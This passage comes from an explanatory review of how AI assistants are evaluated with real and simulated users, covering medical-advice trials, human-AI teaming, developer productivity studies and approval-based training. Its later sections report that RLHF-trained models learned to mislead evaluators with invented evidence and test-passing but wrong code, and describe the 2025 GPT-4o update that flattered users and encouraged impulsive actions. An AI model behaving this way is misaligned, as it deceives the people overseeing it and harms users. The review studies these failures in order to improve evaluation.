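Dou and colleagues may also have made prediction easier by drawing each profile from the conversation they wanted to reproduce. If a profile records that a student still struggled with a concept, it may partly reveal how well the assistant taught. They later used profiles from their dataset to rank 18 assistants, but people had rated only some of them. A stricter test would draw profiles from one set of conversations and use them to predict how the same users rate assistants they haven't yet used.

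### Can better simulators close the gap?

The simplest fix is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after mistakes. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer. The USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This shows that fixing one behaviour can make others worse, though a test of one prompt on 50 tasks doesn't prove that prompting can't work.

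Other researchers train models on human conversations or responses, and the results depend heavily on the task. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised models on τ-bench, and none scored above 67.2 on the USI. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with all four than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following a complicated brief, so a low success rate is not evidence that a simulator is realistic.

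Two of the same models did much better in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026), which used requests for help with coding and writing. The simulator only had to pursue a general goal. The study also compared the whole range of behaviour, since averages can hide a lack of variety. If half of all customers write 2 words and the other half write 24, a simulator that always writes 13 has the right average but doesn't write like any of them.

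Mehri and colleagues took 5,000 real conversations for each task from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. A language model described how each user made requests, gave background information and responded to the assistant. The researchers did the same for simulated conversations with the same goals, then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, then

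missed behaviour = Σ P(c) × log(P(c) / Q(c))

This sum grows when real users often do something that simulated users rarely do. Swapping P and Q measures the opposite error, behaviour that is more common in the simulation than among real users. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines both kinds of error and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

For coding, the best of the 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence of 0.246 from real users, compared with 0.028 between two sets of real users. For writing, the best simulator, UserLM-8B, had a divergence of 0.411, compared with 0.020 between two sets of real users. UserLM-8B had an advantage because it had been trained on WildChat. In coding, Gemini failed to reproduce users who wrote tersely and gave orders, and it produced users who, unlike the real ones, were full of thanks and greetings. Some of the measured gap may arise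 because the real users had talked to different assistants from the one in the simulations, and people adapt to the assistant they are using.

Mixing simulators helped a little. When the researchers chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the divergence for coding fell from 0.246 to 0.226. But many simulators behave alike, so a developer who gets the same result with several of them has weaker confirmation than if they behaved differently from one another.

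Simulated users can also be based on real ones. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, extracted 7,275 profiles from WildChat conversations. With these profiles, simulated users matched real ones on five aspects of behaviour 45.3% of the time, up from 24.2%. The profiles also lowered agents' success on τ-bench by a little over three percentage points on average. A drop would be expected if ordinary simulators are too easy on agents, but to learn whether the new scores are more accurate, researchers would have to compare them with results from people doing the same tasks. People asking a chatbot for help, as in WildChat, may also behave differently from customers who want a refund, as in τ-bench.

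Zhu and colleagues also found that simulators exaggerate the behaviour described in handwritten instructions, to an extent that varies widely between models. This is a concern for newer benchmarks that give simulated customers particular moods, because an agent that copes with a simulated angry customer may not cope with a real one. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) lists three such benchmarks, including itself.

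Other new tools vary the setting rather than the simulated customer's mood. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor to τ-bench in which the simulated customer also has tools, as when someone follows technical-support instructions on their own device. *T1-Bench* (2026) is a fully automated test that covers more kinds of service. Neither change makes the simulated customer more like a person. For *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for building simulated users, two graduate students rated how human the messages seemed. Such ratings can catch obviously artificial messages, but a convincing simulated customer may still give the agent information that a real one would have left out. To predict an agent's success, developers also need to compare how it performs with simulated customers and with real people on the same tasks.

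## Why do people get less from a capable assistant than it can do alone?

Developers sometimes test a model without users. They give it the whole problem and treat its score as a forecast of what people will achieve with its help. One study of medical advice provides a good check on this forecast, because it tested the same models alone, with real people and with simulated patients.

### Where the right answer gets lost

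In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

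Participants imagined that they had the symptoms. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Naming at least one condition on the doctors' list counted as correct.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

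| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, 26 percentage points were lost because no relevant condition came up in the conversation, and at least another 34 were lost between the conversation and the final answer. People evidently found it hard to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions people then named, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

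The fall from 95% to under 35% probably exaggerates the loss, because people named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that names several has more chances to be right. Choosing a course of action is a fairer comparison, since everyone had to pick exactly one. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases and people using them in under 44.2%, a gap of about 12 points.

The control group, which had no model, chose the right course of action about as often as the people with one. It did better at naming a relevant condition, with odds of success 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the answers from people with a model were correct, that ratio would put the control group at about 47%. The uplift U, the ratio of success with the model to success without it, would then be about 0.7.

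### What happened in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. For example, one person given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors ask about such things because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

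The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the person gave more detail. In two others, it focused on an unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In an unusual pair of conversations, two people described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o in similar words, with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly. Thirty transcripts are too few to show how common each failure was, but they show that both the people and the models contributed.

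Neither of the usual inexpensive tests predicted these failures. The models answered 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

GPT-4o also played the patients in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. They were more successful than real people, much like the simulated customers in τ-bench. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

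The simulated patients' results also did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing a course of action, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. On naming conditions, the two sets of scores showed no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because each rests on ten scenarios, and the study tried only one set of instructions for the simulated patient.

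### Real patients and newer models

The participants were not ill, and they earned £2.25 whatever they answered. A real patient can say where it hurts when the model asks and has a reason to keep asking questions, but doesn't have a written account of their symptoms to refer to, as the participants did. The control group was acting too, so acting alone can't explain why it did better at naming conditions. Acting could still matter if worried patients would have had longer and more careful conversations with a model.

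In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 people used the Fitbit app to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers compared the assistant's top five diagnoses with the one that participants later reported receiving from a health professional. The versions that asked follow-up questions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led version. It made no significant difference whether the questions came from a standard medical interview or the model chose them.

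This supports the idea that people leave out what the model needs, and suggests that a better interview could help. But Breda and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, scored the assistant's list and not what the patient concluded from it. In the Oxford study, more of the loss came after the model had made its suggestions, and a better interview may not reduce that loss. The accuracy figures also depend on self-reported diagnoses, which only 1,228 participants provided.

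*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect on the patient. The study, offered to 5,960 US adults on the Google Health App, compared a minimally instructed chatbot with two that guided people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. People who used the guided versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. They answered a survey right after the conversation, so their answers don't show whether the appointment went better.

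The models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and much more capable ones have appeared since. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether people would benefit. A model's score when tested alone also depends on the format of the test. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), researchers asked five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, how urgently someone needed care. The models were right 63.6% of the time when they had to answer in a fixed format and 70.1% when the question and answer were more natural. The format can therefore shift a comparison between a person with a model and the model alone by several points.

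Trained users may benefit more easily. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among the less senior physicians and from 59% to 83% among the senior ones. The study had no control group that diagnosed the cases twice without the suggestions, so some of the gain may come from the second look, though about 25 points would be a large gain from a second look alone.

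The format of the model's advice also had a large effect on how much physicians gained from it in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment using radiology cases. A standard answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, and neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. The small gain from the list fits the Oxford result, in which people received several suggestions and struggled to choose among them. But none of these studies repeats the Oxford experiment with members of the public and a model from 2026, so it is unclear whether its result still holds.

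### Novices in a laboratory

Some help is hard to give in words. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners carry out laboratory work that could be misused. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. In one group, 77 participants could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in. The models ran without the separate filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the result.

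The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing a sequence of three tasks. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but with only nine successes, this is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time.

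Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in the study in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range.

If 20% of novices would complete some task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that 28% would do so with a language model. The interval runs from 15% to 52%, which includes a modest harm, no effect and more than a doubling. It makes a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, unlikely. The researchers put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

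Even that conclusion covers only the average effect on similar people over eight weeks, using models from mid-2025. A safety team also has to consider unusually able novices, newer models and tools built on them. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. They also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less reliable than one planned in advance.

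The participants' progress suggests that the models helped a little. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them the model group had a higher completion rate than the other group. But people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. A video can show hand movements that are hard to describe in writing. The participants weren't the only source of error, since the models often gave wrong technical details in another task.

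No one can compare these results with those of a model working alone, because a language model can't do the physical work. The trial measures uplift, unlike the exams on which models outperform experts. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, funded the trial. Each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

### An assistant that doesn't wait to be asked

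The best-known case of people benefiting from an assistant comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, provide most of the care there. Penda's first assistant gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

Penda then rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, to run in the background. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, GPT-4o checks it and returns one of three signals. Green means no concern, yellow is advice the clinician may open, and red is a warning the clinician must read before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. In an early version, the check ran when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, which was often too late because the clinician had already explained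 the plan and was reluctant to take it back.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. This group avoided one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, because the share of visits with an initial red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

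Patients in the AI group, however, were not clearly more likely to get better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The reviewers judged clinicians' written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to complete the record may improve the record more than the care. The study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, apart from one at Nairobi County, and both the clinic and the model's developer had an interest in a good result.

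A later trial in the same network was more independent. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in it, though OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

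The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a diagnosis missed. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjusted estimate favours the tool even though the raw failure rate was higher with it, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of the others.

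Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. As in the earlier study, the records improved. Expert reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool.

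Even professionals in the trial often disregarded some or all of the advice. The experts examined 1,000 red warnings and considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was not justified in 72% of cases.

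The Oxford study also tested GPT-4o. It brought no benefit to members of the public there, but in Nairobi it improved at least the clinicians' records, so the better result didn't come from a more capable model. The clinicians could judge its advice better, and AI Consult read what they had already written, so they didn't have to work out what to ask. The two settings differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

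### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

The Penda studies compare clinicians with and without the tool, but not with the model alone. They can therefore show *augmentation*, an uplift above 1, but not *synergy*, where the pair also beats the model alone. Augmentation may be all that matters where the law or safety requires a person to decide. Otherwise, if the pair does no better than the model alone, it is unclear why both are needed.

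Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation

On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

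People and the AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. A set of experiments that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks illustrates this pattern.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
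| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A rough calculation shows what this would mean. Assume that the person and the AI make mistakes independently, and that the final answer is right when both are right and wrong when both are wrong. Then

success together = P(both right) + q × P(exactly one right)

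where q is how often the person sides with the right one. For the hotel reviews, 0.69 = 0.40 + q × 0.48, so q is about 60%. Always following the AI would have given 69%, so people's own judgement made things worse. For the birds, q is about 86%, whereas people who always kept their own answer would have reached only 61%.

This plausibly explains the Oxford result too. Members of the public know less medicine than the model, so they are poorly placed to judge which of its suggestions to keep. If so, a better model could improve people's results and still widen the gap between them and the model.

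The type of task also mattered. When people chose among fixed options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19, though this gain was not itself distinguishable from zero. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI different parts of the work in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better.

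These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up that covers newer generative systems, finds much the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. That shortfall is larger than the 0.23 in the 2024 analysis, but the uncertainty is large enough that it may not have changed. The 0.35 also rests on only 171 results, compared with 1,955 for the 0.53, because few studies measured the AI alone. In both analyses, results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are poor predictors of how any particular system will perform.

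Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that in most of them, participants weren't told whether their answers were right, so they had no way to learn when the AI was reliable. Synergy was somewhat higher in the studies that did give this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when people also received feedback and with negative synergy when they didn't. The studies differed in other ways too, so showing that feedback is the cause would require an experiment that gives it to only some participants. The Oxford participants began the second scenario without learning whether they had chosen correctly in the first.

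## Can people tell whether the agent did well?

Programmers get better feedback than the people in the Oxford study, because they can run their code and see whether it works. But they can't tell how long the job would have taken without AI, and their guesses about this can be badly wrong.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The participants were 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed,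 developers could choose any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Fixing the tasks before the coin flip matters because AI can change what people count as a task. If the researchers had counted finished pieces of code, a developer could have looked more productive with AI just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. They compared times instead:

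S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Over 246 tasks, S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The developers took longer when they could use AI. (The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% corrects for this.)

Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%. Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

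The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would be long: their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They were wrong about how AI changed those times, which nobody could observe because nobody did the same task both with and without it. By the trial's estimate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 with it. A developer who believes that AI saved 20% on that task must think it would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes.

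Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but some of their time went to writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some developers said AI made the work easier, which may have made it feel faster, but the study didn't test this explanation. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, acknowledges in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial does not fully explain the gap between what developers believed and what was measured.

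Becker and colleagues also warn against generalising from the slowdown. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute, and the projects were large and old and had strict quality standards.

### Why METR changed the design

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues explain why they don't trust its results. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

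Random assignment can't correct for this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each, which reduces the total from 20 hours to 14, or by 30%. If the developer withholds two of those four, the trial will show a reduction from 16 hours to 13, or 19%. If the developer withholds all four, the trial will show no reduction.

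In the raw results, task time with AI changed by −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest that AI saves time, but both intervals include zero. METR (2026) thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the missing people and tasks are those AI was expected to help most. It also thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

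Other problems made the estimates harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long the task had taken.

Each of METR's possible remedies has a drawback. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to join and the estimate would be less precise. Short, well-paid experiments might keep developers taking part, but the results would apply less well to ordinary work.

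### What later data show

Another option is to give everyone the same task. METR tried this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 / 4.4). Nobody had to give up AI, which removes that reason for refusing to take part. But the design only compares one model with another, so it can't show whether Opus 4.6 made people faster or slower than they would have been without AI.

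A company's overall progress is a different kind of evidence. METR examined internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It measures how fast models improve, so it isn't an update to the 19% figure. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

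People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are much higher than the 2025 trial would suggest. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For the value of their work, the median estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI speeds up some unimportant jobs. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week and count that as a huge gain in speed, although the project hardly needed a dashboard.

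METR doubts that even the figures for value are accurate. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. It also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

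OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers would typically give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Neither figure measures how much sooner a researcher finishes a project with the agents.

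The 19% slowdown was measured with early 2025 tools and an unusual group of programmers, so it should not be used as an estimate for current tools. AI probably saves many programmers time now, but how much is uncertain, partly because people who rely on AI no longer want to work without it for a comparison.

### When approval is the training signal

A programmer who overestimates an agent may waste some time. The consequences are wider when developers use people's judgements to train the agent, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The algorithm then favours whatever raises approval, which includes correct answers and wrong answers that look correct. If c is the share of answers that are correct,

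approval = c × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − c) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and people accept 70% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 50%. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive and people accept 48% of them, approval rises to 59%, though the model is no more accurate.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in two small language models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Evaluators judged output from before and after training, without being told which version they were seeing. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

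| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

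Approval rose in all three cases while accuracy barely changed. In the first case, evaluators ended up with an error rate above the 50% expected from guessing. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as quotations with plausible statistics, and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed simple tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem.

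In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. Accuracy improved, and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. In the programming task, though, the researchers had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests instead of using human ratings. They meant this to imitate how people check code, since a pilot had shown that people mostly write a few simple tests. The reward matched people's judgements almost as well as two people's judgements matched each other.

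The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce misleading answers without anyone intending it. Its percentages come from tests of small models from 2024 with people working under time limits, so they are weak evidence of how often current models mislead their users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Approval later misled OpenAI on a much larger scale. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too *sycophantic*, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

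Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results indicated that people liked the update. However, some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of OpenAI's tests before release measured sycophancy specifically.

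The company had to weigh favourable figures against a few experts' unease about the update. It trusted the users' response and released the update, but later described this decision as "the wrong call".

When training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B tests also used thumbs-up ratings as a measure, so they shared a flaw with the training, as can happen with human proxies. Although the tests involved real people, they too rewarded the model for winning approval.

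It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. It did not report an experiment that removed only the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of the model changes over time.

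Users also helped to expose the problem. Within two days of the release, early use and feedback showed OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. Earlier tests with real people had missed the problem because of what the company measured and how it weighed the results.

### What people like, what they believe and what helps

An A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings measures whether people like an agent's replies. The estimates that developers in the METR trial gave afterwards measured whether they believed AI had saved them time, and only the comparison of task times measured whether it had. A study can measure one of these things correctly and still give the wrong result for another.

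People also sometimes underrate an agent. Some Hanabi players scored far more with one agent but preferred another, so a company that relied on their preferences would have rejected the higher-scoring agent.

Whether people like an agent sometimes matters in itself. A programmer might reasonably choose a tool that makes the work slower but less tiring, and a company that sells an enjoyable chatbot needs to know whether people enjoy it. But it is a mistake to treat people's preference for an agent as evidence that it speeds up their work or gives sound advice. This mistake is most serious when someone asks whether to stop a medicine or leave a job, because the reply they like best at the time may harm them.

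Even people who have used an agent for weeks may misjudge whether it helped because, like the METR developers, they haven't seen how they would have done without it. They can answer more reliably about things they have seen, such as when they finished, what they had to redo and whether they still use the result. Researchers can then use a control group to assess whether the agent helped.

### Outcomes, delay and better-informed evaluators

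The most direct remedy is to measure the outcome, as METR did with time and Wen and colleagues did with correctness, but it is hard to choose an outcome that captures what people need. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes an analysis of more than 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and Wharton. Agents that edit code alongside the developer raised the number of lines written by 741%, but software releases by only 20%. Somebody still has to review and test the code. A company that measured lines of code would therefore see a much larger gain than one that counted releases.

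Automatic tests can also be too lenient. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR reports that the people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. An agent trained on such tests may learn to pass them with changes that maintainers would reject, much as the programs in the 2024 experiment satisfied their evaluators.

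Delayed ratings address the short-term feedback that OpenAI blamed. A company could ask users a month after a conversation whether they followed the advice and what happened. Someone who enjoyed hearing that their business plan was brilliant may feel differently once they have spent money on it. By then, users have had time to see the consequences, but they still can't see what would have happened otherwise. After many hours of work with AI, the METR developers still believed it had saved them time. Delayed ratings also arrive too slowly for frequent updates, and the users an agent served worst may have left before they are asked.

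Giving more time to the people whose ratings train the model may not be enough to stop it misleading evaluators. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the reward in the first row of the table imitated ratings from people who had no time limit, and the trained model still misled the evaluators. Part of the fault may lie in the imitation, since a model of people's ratings can be wrong where the people were right. More time might still help the evaluators themselves, because the passages ran to about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read carefully in the three minutes they had. The study did not test whether evaluators would have caught the errors with an hour for each answer.

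Better information may help evaluators more than extra time. An evaluator who could run the benchmark's full set of tests would have seen at once that the program described above failed most of them. Most real work, though, has no such tests. Researchers have proposed giving evaluators a second language model that criticises or argues against the first one's answer. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such assistance had not checked whether it works on subtle, misleading errors, the ones evaluators need help with.

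Expert testers can notice problems that no existing measure covers. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to hold back a release over such concerns even if the A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. But the expert testers' warning was vague, and a company that delayed every release over vague unease would release very little. It would be better for the developer to turn a warning into a measurement before deciding. For example, if testers suspect flattery, the developer can submit the same business plan many times, presenting it as the user's own in half the trials and as a stranger's in the rest, and compare the model's verdicts. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone enjoyed the replies, but the test will find only the kind of flattery that someone thought to look for.

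## What happens when a machine that can injure people misjudges how they will react?

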